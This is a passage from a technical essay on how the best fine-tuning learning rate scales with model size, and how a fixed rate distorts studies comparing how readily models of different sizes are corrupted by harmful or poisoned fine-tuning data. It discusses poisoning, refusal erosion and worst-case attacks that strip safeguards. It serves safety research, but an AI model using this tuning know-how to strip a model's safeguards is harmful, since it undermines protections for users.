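Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives a formula for the best fine-tuning rate:

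LR = 5 × 10⁻⁵ × M × (2000/H)^P

H is the hidden size, or width. M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent P is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. The table gives the rates at the widths of Llama 1B, 8B and 70B.

| Hidden size H | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full fine-tuning | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
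| 8,192 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

When width increases fourfold, the rule's learning rate falls by about two-thirds for Llama but by only a tenth for Qwen. The width calculation is the same for both families, so the exponents probably reflect other differences between them, such as depth or pretraining. The rule also uses the same exponent for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although the theory predicts that the rate should fall more slowly with width for LoRA.

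Thinking Machines reports that the rule loses less than 0.5% against an exhaustive sweep, measured as the excess loss divided by the best loss. That is useful for customers but a weak test of the exponents, because loss changes little near its minimum and a rate that is off by a factor of two may barely raise it. Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study* trains Llama 8B at six rates from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ and finds the lowest training loss at 3 × 10⁻⁴, close to the predicted 2.86 × 10⁻⁴. But neighbouring rates differ by a factor of about three, so the sweep locates the optimum only roughly, and a sweep of one model can't show how the optimum moves with size.

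Thinking Machines' later documentation describes a function, *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_full_finetune_lr_multiplier*, that scales the full fine-tuning rate by 1/√(parameter count) instead of by width. Another function combines this scaling with the LoRA multiplier to carry a known good rate from one model to another. Thinking Machines' LoRA primer originally gave a range of 20 to 100 for that multiplier depending on model size, with 32 for Llama 1B and 128 for Llama 70B, and a later version gives 10 for every size. The hidden-size rule remains available, but Thinking Machines has calibrated it only for Llama and Qwen.

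The revised multipliers matter a good deal for size comparisons. Llama 70B has about seventy times as many parameters as Llama 1B, so scaling the rate by 1/√(parameter count) cuts it by a factor of about eight. The LoRA rate falls by the same factor if the multiplier is 10 at both sizes, but would only halve with the earlier multipliers, which rise fourfold.

Thinking Machines' newest tutorial, *SL Hyperparameters*, recommends a small sweep instead of a formula. It reports that on the same instruction-following dataset, the best LoRA rate was 4 × 10⁻⁴ for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 30B and for DeepSeek V3.1, and 10⁻³ for Nemotron Super 120B. The best rate did not fall with size in these results, but each model had only three or four runs, and for the 120B model at rank 64, held-out loss differed by 0.0009 between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

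### A sweep across nine models

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) is the largest controlled test of how the best learning rate changes with model size. The researchers, who work at Baseten, a company that serves and trains models for customers, fine-tuned six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and three Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B. They used four private customer datasets, covering security, leasing, customer support and documents. Every run used 5,000 examples for one epoch, with a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate.

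The LoRA runs used rank 64 and α = 32, with four batch sizes and five learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³. The full fine-tuning runs used two batch sizes and four rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Of the 1,008 planned runs, 970 achieved a lower validation loss than the model had before fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues discarded the other 38.

They then fitted the same kind of formula as Thinking Machines, with a separate exponent for LoRA. Because the single best rate from each sweep is noisy, they drew a curve through the losses at each rate and chose the formula whose predicted rates gave the lowest loss. For LoRA, the exponent was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both families. The best rate was about 10⁻³ at every size from 0.6B to 32B, and using 10⁻³ everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats (the unit of the −log p loss) compared with tuning the rate for each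 case.

For full fine-tuning, the best rate was near 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the fitted exponents were 0.27 for Qwen and 0.00 for Llama. The 95% intervals were wide, from 0 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0 to 0.97 for Llama. The Llama interval includes the exponents for a flat rate (0), the 1/√n rule (0.5) and the Thinking Machines result, but narrowly excludes the exponent for 1/n (1).

The Qwen interval is more informative because the models' widths span a fivefold range, from 1,024 to 5,120. Even at the top of the interval, the best learning rate would fall by a factor of only about 3.3 over that range. The 1/√(parameter count) rule predicts a factor of about 7, since the 32B model has about 53 times as many parameters as the 0.6B model. O'Neill and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against that rule, at least for Qwen3 on short runs.

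Results from a mixture-of-experts model support the same conclusion. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but a width of 2,048, the same as the dense 1.7B model. The parameter rule would give it about a quarter of the 1.7B model's full fine-tuning rate. O'Neill and colleagues found that its best full fine-tuning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ in six of eight cases, and its best LoRA rate was 10⁻³ in 13 of 16. They also trained models of 80B and 235B parameters at the LoRA default of 10⁻³. Both trained well, but they tried only one LoRA rate on each, so these runs show only that 10⁻³ works at that size.

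The choice of dataset moved the best rate about as much as model size did. The best rate was higher for datasets with more tokens per example, and it varied across the four datasets by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA and 1.8 to 2.1 for full fine-tuning. Batch size hardly mattered. In separate runs on Qwen3-4B and 8B at a rate of 10⁻³, halving LoRA's α from 32 to 16 raised the loss by at most 0.0082 nats, and doubling it to 64 raised the loss by at most 0.0037 nats. Raising the LoRA rank helped up to about 64, although O'Neill and colleagues did not retune the learning rate at each rank.

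At 3 × 10⁻³, the highest learning rate in the LoRA grid, 62 of the 144 runs were unstable, mostly on the larger models, but no run at a lower rate was unstable. The 62 include all 38 discarded runs. Of those, 16 came from Llama 8B, which failed on every dataset and batch size at that rate. The other 24 unstable runs beat the original model but ended well above their own lowest loss.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to larger models having lower optimal learning rates, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the optimum does not change with size. A simpler explanation is that the highest learning rate at which training remains stable falls with model size while the optimum stays the same. The optimum depends on how quickly a model learns at stable rates, so this limit can fall a long way before it forces the optimum down too.

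A calculation based on width fits this reading. A single step changes the output by about the output's own size when η²αn reaches 1. For α = 32, this happens at a learning rate of about 5.5 × 10⁻³ at width 1,024 and 2.8 × 10⁻³ at width 4,096. The failures O'Neill and colleagues report begin in the same range. Because the calculation is so rough, some of this close agreement may be luck. Width also can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B has the same width as Llama 8B but did better at the highest rate.

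### The disagreement over Llama

Thinking Machines recommends a LoRA rate for Llama 8B that is about 40% below the one for Llama 1B, while O'Neill and colleagues recommend the same rate for both. The second finding is weaker evidence against the first than it seems, because the sweep could have missed a difference of the predicted size. The widths of the three Llama models in the sweep differ by at most a factor of two. Over that range, the best rate should fall by a factor of 1.7 under the Thinking Machines exponent and 1.4 under the 1/√n rule, but neighbouring rates in the sweep differ by a factor of about three. Fitting curves through the losses recovers some precision, but not much if the curves are nearly flat near the minimum. The small penalty for using a fixed rate suggests that they are.

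The Qwen result has the same problem, though less severely. Over a fivefold range of width, the 1/√n rule predicts that the best learning rate falls by a factor of 2.2, which is still less than one step of the grid. So the sweep makes a 1/n fall in the LoRA optimum unlikely but doesn't rule out a 1/√n fall, particularly since it used one seed per setting.

The two companies also disagree about the level of the LoRA rate. For Llama 8B, Thinking Machines gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and O'Neill and colleagues 10⁻³. Both used α = 32 in their main experiments, so the multiplier probably isn't the reason. The schedule may explain part of the gap. *LoRA Without Regret* kept the rate constant, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which spends much of the run well below its starting rate. When they reran Qwen3-8B on two datasets with a constant rate, the constant rate did about as well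 as the cosine schedule at 3 × 10⁻⁴ but worse in all six comparisons at 10⁻³, by 0.045 nats on average. For full fine-tuning, the two companies nearly agree, at 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama 8B.

The table shows the LoRA learning rate that each rule implies for Llama 70B relative to Llama 1B. The flat rule is an extrapolation here, because O'Neill and colleagues tested no Llama larger than 8B.

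| Rule for LoRA | Rate for Llama 70B as a share of the rate for Llama 1B |
|---|---|
| Flat, from O'Neill and colleagues | 1.0 |
| 1/√n, from Chen and colleagues | 0.5 |
| Hidden-size rule for Llama, from Thinking Machines | 0.34 |
| 1/√(parameter count) with a fixed multiplier, from Thinking Machines | 0.12 |

The right answer could plausibly lie anywhere in the upper three rows. The last row conflicts with the Qwen data, and the flat rule may not hold at 70B even if it holds at 8B. Llama 8B's learning-rate ceiling is between 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³. If the ceiling falls as 1/√n, Llama 70B's would be between about 7 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³, so a rate of 10⁻³ might be too high.

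Both companies sell fine-tuning services, and both have reason to want a default learning rate that works for every customer without a sweep. This favours judging a rule by whether it increases the loss only slightly, which is the test on which a wrong exponent is hardest to detect. It doesn't obviously favour a rule that keeps the learning rate constant as models grow over one that lowers it. Outsiders also can't rerun the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues, because the datasets belong to Baseten's customers.

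### Models pretrained with μP

Inverse-width scaling of the learning rate is a property of the standard parameterization, though O'Neill and colleagues attribute it to μP. They cite *Tensor Programs V*, which presents μP as a way to keep the learning rate the developer sets constant across widths. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* gives the largest stable Adam rate for hidden layers of width n under the standard parameterization. This rate is proportional to 1/n if the weight changes line up fully with the incoming vectors, and to 1/√n if they don't line up at all. Readers who think the inverse-width rule applies only to μP might wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant to models trained the ordinary way.

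Neither Thinking Machines nor O'Neill and colleagues test whether the best fine-tuning rate moves differently with size in model families pretrained with μP. There is some reason to expect little difference, because μP's per-layer learning rates are settings for the pretraining optimizer and are not stored in the finished weights. Full fine-tuning with ordinary software and one learning rate applies η to the hidden matrices instead of η/n, so each step again moves their outputs by about ηn. LoRA software creates new A and B matrices, whose starting sizes don't depend on how the model was pretrained. The vectors and gradients inside the model could still differ in size, and both arguments assume that this size is independent of width. μP aims to make that assumption true, so the width arithmetic may describe these models better than it describes Llama.

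### Why the rate with the lowest loss may not change behaviour most

All of the rules above are meant to approximate η*, the learning rate that minimizes loss, but safety researchers measure other outcomes, such as how often the model answers harmful requests.

Within one task and one model, loss is a fair guide to how well the model learns the task. O'Neill and colleagues scored 220 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama 8B on the customers' evaluations, and runs with lower loss generally scored higher. The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with a higher score. But the customers' data had been written to help models pass those evaluations, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour outside the task.

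Models with similar validation loss can differ widely in abilities outside the fine-tuning task. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant one. Validation loss was 0.14 with the decaying rate and 0.13 with the constant rate. On IFEval, a benchmark of how well a model follows explicit instructions, the 8B model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.39 after training with the decaying rate, and 0.15 after training with the constant rate. This was one run of each kind, and IFEval doesn't measure safety. But if refusals erode in the same way, one of two models with similar loss could have lost much more of its safety training than the other.

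O'Neill and colleagues found a similar split when they compared optimizers on the same model. They tuned the learning rate separately for AdamW and for Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. The two reached nearly the same loss and task quality, but the models trained with Muon scored 0.09 higher on IFEval on average.

In data poisoning, two learning rates can give nearly the same average loss but very different behaviour. If harmful examples make up 2% of the tokens and one rate lowers the loss on them by 0.5 nats more than the other, each token of a harmful answer is about 1.6 times as probable under that rate, and these factors multiply over the whole answer. The average loss differs by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 nats, which is the margin within which O'Neill and colleagues treat two rates as equally good. If the held-out examples are all harmless, their loss does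 not directly measure the effect on harmful ones.

Feng and colleagues dealt with this by choosing, at each rank, the learning rate that made the student express the teacher's preference most strongly, excluding rates at which its answers became incoherent. This measures how far fine-tuning can push a model, which would matter to an attacker trying to remove its safeguards. Choosing the rate by loss instead measures how far a well-tuned run happens to push the model, which would matter to a company fine-tuning on slightly contaminated data. The two methods could also rank model sizes differently, because if a larger model becomes unstable at a lower learning rate, there is less room to strengthen the behaviour by raising the rate above the one that minimises loss.

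## How a fixed learning rate distorts a size comparison, and what to hold constant instead

Two models that are equally easy to corrupt can still look very different in a study that trains both at the same learning rate. The apparent difference depends on how far apart their optimal rates are and how steeply harm rises with the rate. Published studies seldom report enough to calculate either, so it helps to start with a hypothetical pair of models whose size has no effect on how easily they are corrupted.

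### A worked example

Suppose that two models refuse every harmful request at first, and that after fine-tuning on harmful data each has a StrongREJECT score of

score = 0.8x² / (x² + 0.09)

where x is the relative learning rate, η/η*. Model size does not appear in the formula, so two models that train at the same fraction of their optimal rates end up with the same score. At low rates the score grows as x², so doubling the rate roughly quadruples it. It reaches 0.40, half its maximum, at x = 0.3 and 0.73 at the optimal rate, then levels off just below 0.8.

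The formula is made up, but some evidence supports a slow start followed by a steep rise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. While that distance grew from 0 to 6.0, a safety rating of the model's answers fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The rating then dropped below 1.0, even though the weights were moving more slowly. These measurements come from successive steps of one run, not from runs at different learning rates, so they support the curve only loosely.

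Suppose the small model has a width of 2,048, like Llama 1B, and the large one has a width of 8,192, like Llama 70B. Under the Thinking Machines rule for Llama, their optimal LoRA rates are 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. A researcher who fine-tunes both at 5 × 10⁻⁵ trains the small model at 10% of its optimal rate and the large one at 30%. Their scores are 0.08 and 0.40, so the large model appears almost five times as susceptible, although the two respond identically when trained at the same fraction of their optimal rates.

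Under the rule for Qwen, the optimal rate barely changes with width. Both models then train at roughly a tenth of their optimal rate and score 0.08 and 0.10, a difference that would probably be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. The table shows the same calculation for other fixed rates.

| Fixed rate | Small model, Llama rule | Large model, Llama rule | Small model, Qwen rule | Large model, Qwen rule |
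|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻³, both models are on the flat part of the curve and the gap closes. A researcher who used that rate would report that size makes no difference, while one who used 10⁻⁴ would report a gap of 0.39 between the same two models.

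The largest possible gap has a simple form. If the small model's optimal rate is k times the large model's, the gap is widest when the two models fall equally far (on a logarithmic scale) on either side of x = 0.3, where the curve is steepest. It is then

0.8 × (k − 1)/(k + 1)

Under the Llama rule, k is 2.95 and the gap is at most 0.40, at a learning rate of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. Under the 1/√n rule, k is 2 and the gap is at most 0.27, and under the Qwen rule it is at most 0.04. How the LoRA optimum moves with width is unsettled, so the bias could be anything from nothing to half the range of the score.

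### When the bias runs the other way

A fixed rate makes the larger model look more susceptible if the optimal rate falls with size and harm is still rising with the rate. If the optimal rate rises with size, the smaller model looks more susceptible instead. Thinking Machines' small sweeps of two Nemotron models, with best rates of 4 × 10⁻⁴ at 30B and 10⁻³ at 120B, are slight evidence that this could happen. At those optima and a fixed rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the formula gives the 30B model a score of 0.12 and the 120B model 0.02.

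The formula also omits the learning rate above which real models break down. O'Neill and colleagues' LoRA runs began to fail at 3 × 10⁻³, about three times their best rate. If each model in the example breaks down at x = 3, the large one does so at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the small one at about 1.5 × 10⁻³. At a fixed rate of 10⁻³, the small model would still score 0.78, while the large one would produce garbled text.

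Garbled answers affect the comparison differently depending on how the study measures harm. StrongREJECT scores them near zero, which makes the large model look robust. A test that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance makes the same model look thoroughly corrupted. Studies of emergent misalignment usually drop incoherent answers, so past the learning-rate ceiling their percentages may be based on only a few answers.

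A fixed rate can also hide a real difference. Suppose the large model is more resistant and needs twice the small model's relative rate to reach half the maximum score, so that 0.36 replaces 0.09 in its formula. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, with the Llama optima, it still scores 0.16, twice the small model's 0.08. If it needed 2.95 times the relative rate, the two effects would cancel exactly, and the researcher would find no effect of size.

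### Memorization studies that varied the rate

Researchers who study memorization face the same problem, and some of them have varied the learning rate to check their findings about model size. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of 125 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 103 million tokens of text. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first among all possible next tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorize 90% of the tokens.

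The learning rate in these runs fell from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 10⁻⁴ for the largest, a factor of six, while the width rose from 768 to 5,120, a factor of nearly seven. This is close to the 1/n rule. If higher rates speed up memorization, as Tirumala and colleagues expected, the lower rates slowed the larger models and cannot explain their lead.

Tirumala and colleagues then trained several of the sizes over a range of rates. At a fixed rate, the larger model still reached 90% in fewer passes. For each model, the number of passes needed fell as the rate rose, then increased once the rate was too high. The larger models were generally less sensitive to the rate.

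Comparing the models across a sweep of learning rates gives much better evidence than comparing them at one fixed rate. If the larger model is faster at every rate in the sweep, it is already ahead at the smaller model's best rate, and switching the larger model to its own best rate can only widen the lead. If the models differed only in their optimal rates, the larger model's curve would be shifted towards lower rates, and it would be slower than the smaller model at the highest rates.

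The result is still a limited guide to safety fine-tuning, partly because these models started from random weights. The measure also counts tokens that a model could have guessed without seeing the text, so part of the larger models' advantage may be that they predict text better in general. When Tirumala and colleagues trained models to fill in masked words on the same data, the smaller models reached the lower memorization thresholds first.

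A more recent study of fine-tuning found a less consistent effect of size. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the openly released Pythia family on text containing private details. One dataset was student essays with the names, email addresses and phone numbers marked. They scored memorization by how well a model's probabilities separated private details in its training set from those in essays it was not trained on, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each run stopped at its lowest validation loss.

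Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained 70M, 160M and 1B models at each of three learning rates, 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. At every rate the 1B model memorized the most, and the 160M model usually memorized the least. In another series they trained the two smaller models at 10⁻⁴ and the 1B model at 10⁻⁵, and the 1B model memorized less than the 70M model. They write that this result does not show that larger models are safer, because "it compares rates, not sizes".

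This is the confound in reverse, because the learning rate differed between models and that difference produced the trend. Lowering the rate for larger models isn't automatically fairer. The 1B model has about 14 times as many parameters as the 70M one, so even Thinking Machines' 1/√(parameter count) rule would cut its rate by a factor of less than four, but the series cut it by a factor of ten.

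The sweeps don't show which learning rates would have made the comparison fair. Held-out loss got worse as the rate rose, gradually up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and sharply at 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the best rate seems to be at or below 10⁻⁵, the lowest rate tested. This makes it impossible to tell how far above its own best rate each model was trained. The 1B model memorized more under the same recipe at the three shared rates, but it's unclear whether it would still do so if each model were trained at its own best rate.

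The effect of size also varied between datasets. In one, each clinical case had an invented patient identifier, and the model had to give the diagnosis from the identifier alone. With 20 cases and a fixed recipe, the memorization score rose from about 0.3 for the 70M model to about 0.8 for models of 410M and above. Each model was run only once, and with 20 diagnoses chance alone can produce a score of 0.26. On a third dataset, of invented job applications, models of 70M, 160M and 1B all scored close to 0.25.

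### A precedent from pretraining

Conflicting estimates of how to spend pretraining compute show how much a size trend can depend on training settings that suit some model sizes better than others. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.88, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 7.6 times larger and train it on only 1.3 times as much text. This estimate influenced the size of GPT-3. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.5, which means increasing model size and text by about 3.2 times each.

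In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the causes of the disagreement with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began with settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues and changed them in stages. The table gives their exponents for one of two datasets, and the exponents for the other were similar.

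| Stage | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Settings close to the 2020 study | 0.835 |
| Counting the compute used by the output layer | 0.706 |
| Warmup in proportion to model size | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ chosen for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

Two of these stages each correct a setting that was the same for every model. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup, the period in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its full value, for all sizes. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for the smaller models was about as long as the best training run or longer. They also used one batch size of about 524,000 tokens, which left the best small models with only a few hundred steps. Both settings made the small models perform worse and so exaggerated the benefit of size. Correcting each lowered the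 loss by up to 0.5 nats at small scales but hardly at all at large ones.

This is a precedent for tuning by size in general, but it does not isolate the learning rate, because Porian and colleagues changed the rate together with the batch size and β₂, the Adam setting that controls how far back the optimizer averages squared gradients. They first swept the rate and batch size with β₂ fixed at 0.95, and got poor results at small batch sizes until they varied β₂ too. So a sweep can mislead if it leaves another important setting at a value that suits only some of the runs.

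### Four comparisons and the questions they answer

Whether a fixed learning rate is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to know about size and susceptibility. There are at least four possible questions, and each requires holding something different constant. The last column of the table shows each comparison for the invented models, using the Llama optima and a stability ceiling of x = 3.

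| Comparison | Held constant | Question | Scores, small and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | Learning rate and all other settings | What happens when people use one recipe on models of different sizes? | 0.08 and 0.40 at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Own optimum | Relative learning rate, at 1 | What happens when a developer tunes each model well for the task? | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| Worst case | Range of recipes and number of attempts | How much harm can an attacker cause? | 0.79 and 0.79 |
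| Equal learning | How well each model has learned the training task | How much harm comes with a given amount of learning? | 0.40 and 0.40, with the small model at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

A fixed rate is correct for comparing models under the same recipe. Suppose a company fine-tunes every customer's model at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its large model ends up with a score of 0.40 and its small one with 0.08. The company should worry more about the large one. Adjusting the rates would give the wrong answer, because it would describe runs that the company never carries out. But the result applies only to that recipe. If the company raised its default to 3 × 10⁻⁴, the scores would be 0.64 and 0.78, less than half as far apart. The larger model changing more under one recipe therefore doesn't show that larger models are easier to corrupt.

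The own-optimum comparison suits a developer who tunes each model for a legitimate task on data that happens to contain some harmful examples. It removes the distortion in the worked example if η* is estimated well, but its result also depends on the stopping rule. In the essay experiments of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, the 70M model reached its lowest validation loss after four to eight epochs and the 1B model after one or two, so stopping at the lowest loss gave the small model several times as many passes over each private detail. Training for a fixed number of epochs would have given both models the same number of passes. They conclude that a claim about scale has to specify both the learning rate and the stopping rule.

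In the worst-case comparison, the researcher tries many recipes on each model and keeps the most harmful result that is still coherent, as TamperBench, a benchmark of attacks on model safeguards, does. Every model has to get the same number of attempts, because the highest of twenty noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of three. A laboratory that does twenty runs on a 1B model and three on a 70B model could find the small one more vulnerable for that reason alone. The range of learning rates also has to suit each model. If every rate in the search is too low for the small model, its worst case will look milder than it is.

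The equal-learning comparison trains each model to the same loss on the fine-tuning data and then measures the harm. In the worked example, if learning also depends only on the relative rate, the small model needs a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to match what the large one learns at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and their scores are then equal. In practice, a large model usually starts with a lower loss, so matching the final loss can mean that it has learned less from the fine-tuning data, while matching the improvement in loss can leave the two models at different final losses.

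Matching the loss doesn't remove the effect of the learning rate either. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned the 70M and 160M models on 200 clinical cases at three learning rates and compared the runs at points where they had reached the same training loss. On a memorization score based on the model's own probabilities, runs at the smallest rate leaked less at every level of loss. Even after all the runs had reached about zero training loss, the scores at the smallest and largest rates differed by 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that larger steps imprint more details of each example. A researcher who matches training loss across sizes therefore still has to report, and preferably match, the relative rate.

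### Why a fitted law is a weaker adjustment than a sweep

The own-optimum comparison requires a value of η* for each model. This value can come from a fitted law, such as the fine-tuning rules of Thinking Machines or O'Neill and colleagues, or from training each model at several rates and finding the best, which takes more compute.

A learning-rate law fitted to one model family can adjust the rates in the wrong direction for another. Suppose a researcher uses the Llama rule to set rates of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the small model and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the large one, but the models' optimum follows the Qwen rule. The small model trains at nearly its true optimum and scores 0.73, while the large one trains at 0.37 of its optimum and scores 0.48. The researcher would report that larger models are more robust and that the study controlled for the learning rate. The error would have been only 0.02 with one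 fixed rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The law may also be too rough for this purpose, even if it is accurate enough for its own, because the harm score can change where the loss barely does. In the example, halving the optimal rate lowers the harm score from 0.73 to 0.59, and doubling it raises the score to 0.78. The best rate also depends on the dataset, and O'Neill and colleagues fitted their law to customer data that may be very different from a set of harmful requests.

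Porian and colleagues offer some support for fitted laws. They swept models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws for the best rate and batch size, and tested them at 220 million and 901 million. But they fitted and applied the laws using the same architecture and training set-up. Their learning rates also differed by a factor of two to three from those given by a similarly fitted law from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In the worked example, an error of that size on the large model alone could be as big as the confound that the law was meant to remove.

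A law for setting the learning rate also gives only one rate per model, and so only one point on each model's curve of score against learning rate. Sweeping the rate traces the whole curve, including the region where the score is most sensitive to the rate and the point where the model breaks. It therefore makes sense to use a law to choose where to start the sweep.

### A scale-adjusted sweep

In a scale-adjusted sweep, the researcher trains each model at several learning rates, over a range centred on that model's own optimum. The models should come from one family, such as Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B, since models from different families differ in pretraining data and safety training as well as in size. Safety training may still vary within a family, but using one family removes the largest differences. The researcher should record width and depth as well as parameter count, since the optimal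 rate might vary with any of them.

The rest of the recipe stays the same across sizes, including the batch size, number of steps, schedule, and LoRA rank and α. This limits the question to learning rates, but Porian and colleagues' experience with β₂ is a reason to check that none of the constant settings severely impairs training at one end of the size range. A quick check is whether the best held-out loss changes smoothly with size. In their experiments, only the well-tuned runs produced a smooth loss trend that extrapolated well to larger budgets.

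The researcher then finds η* for each model on a benign measure, such as the loss on held-out harmless examples. Choosing the rate that produces the most harm would make the study a worst-case comparison. It would also exaggerate the harm, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, and the exaggeration could vary with size if some models' results are noisier than others'. The benign measure may not track how much a model has learned from the harmful examples, but it keeps a size trend in harm from influencing the choice of rate.

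Neighbouring rates in this search should differ by no more than a factor of two. If the lowest loss falls at either end of the grid, as it appears to have done in the essay sweeps of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, the optimum lies outside the grid and the researcher has to extend the range. Fitting a smooth curve through the losses gives a better estimate of the best rate than picking the single best run.

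After finding η* for each model, the researcher trains every model on the harmful data at the same relative rates, for example ⅛, ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 times its optimum. If the training set is mostly harmless with a little poison mixed in, one set of runs can be used both to find η* and to measure harm, because each run gives a loss on harmless held-out examples and a harm score. The absolute rates then have to span a wide enough range for every model to cover the same relative range. Adding one shared absolute rate, such as 5 × 10⁻⁵, takes one more run per model and lets readers compare the results with earlier fixed-rate studies.

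Each setting needs several random seeds because Fraser and colleagues' results varied so much between seeds. Four sizes, six rates and three seeds make 72 runs. Fine-tuning a control copy on harmless data at each rate also helps, as Schreiber and Goldstein do with secure code, because comparing against it can remove part of the learning rate's direct effect. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' essay experiments, the memorization score based on the model's own probabilities rose from near chance to about 0.5 between the lowest and highest rates. A score that compared each model with a second one trained at the same rate on other essays rose only from about 0.45 to 0.6.

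Runs that diverge or become incoherent belong in the results as failures, along with their learning rates. Silently dropping them may remove the highest rates from the results for the largest models but not for the small ones. The highest stable learning rate may also fall faster with model size than the optimal rate does, which is one reading of O'Neill and colleagues' data. Two models trained at twice their optimal rates would then be at different distances from breaking down, and only the record of failures would show this.

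The next step is to test whether the effect of size depends on the rate, which statisticians call an interaction. A simple version fits

transformed score = a + b × log(size) + c × log(x) + d × log(size) × log(x)

At x = 1 the logarithm of x is zero, so b is the effect of size when each model trains at its own optimum. If the interaction d is clearly different from zero, the effect of size depends on the relative learning rate, and a single statement that larger models are more or less susceptible would be misleading.

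The transformation matters because scores have a floor and a ceiling. In the worked example, the suitable one is ln(score/(0.8 − score)), which turns the curve into a straight line in log(x). If a researcher sweeps both models over the same absolute rates, without dividing by η*, the raw gap opens and closes as the rate rises, but on the transformed scale the large model leads by the same amount at every rate. A test on that scale for an interaction between size and learning rate would find none. The researcher might then conclude that the size effect is robust to the learning rate, when it comes entirely from the difference in optimal rates. Plotting the scores against η/η* makes the difference between the models disappear.

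The table shows the sweep for the invented models with the Llama optima. The last column replaces the large model with the truly more resistant one, which needs twice the relative rate to reach half the maximum score.

| Relative rate | Rate for small model | Rate for large model | Score of both models, equally susceptible | Score of a more resistant large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅛ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.03 |
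| ¼ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| ½ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.78 | 0.73 |

If the models are equally susceptible, the false gap of 0.32 seen at 5 × 10⁻⁵ disappears at every relative rate. If the large model is more resistant, it now scores lower than the small one at every relative rate, whereas at the fixed rate it scored twice as high. At four times the optimum, both models would be past the assumed ceiling.

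These results assume that the researcher knows η* exactly. If the estimate for the large model were 1.5 times too high, a run meant for x = 0.3 would be at 0.45 and would score 0.55 instead of 0.40, a false size effect of 0.15. At x = 1 the same mistake would raise the score only from 0.73 to 0.77. Errors in η* therefore distort the score most on the steep part of the curve, where a study is also most likely to detect a difference. A researcher can address this by carrying the uncertainty through to the final result. Porian and colleagues did this for the best model size by adding realistic noise to their measured losses many times and recalculating the optimum each time. Applied to η*, the same procedure would give a range of relative rates for each run, and a size effect that appears at only one end of that range would not be safe to report.

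## Claims that larger models absorb harmful training data more readily

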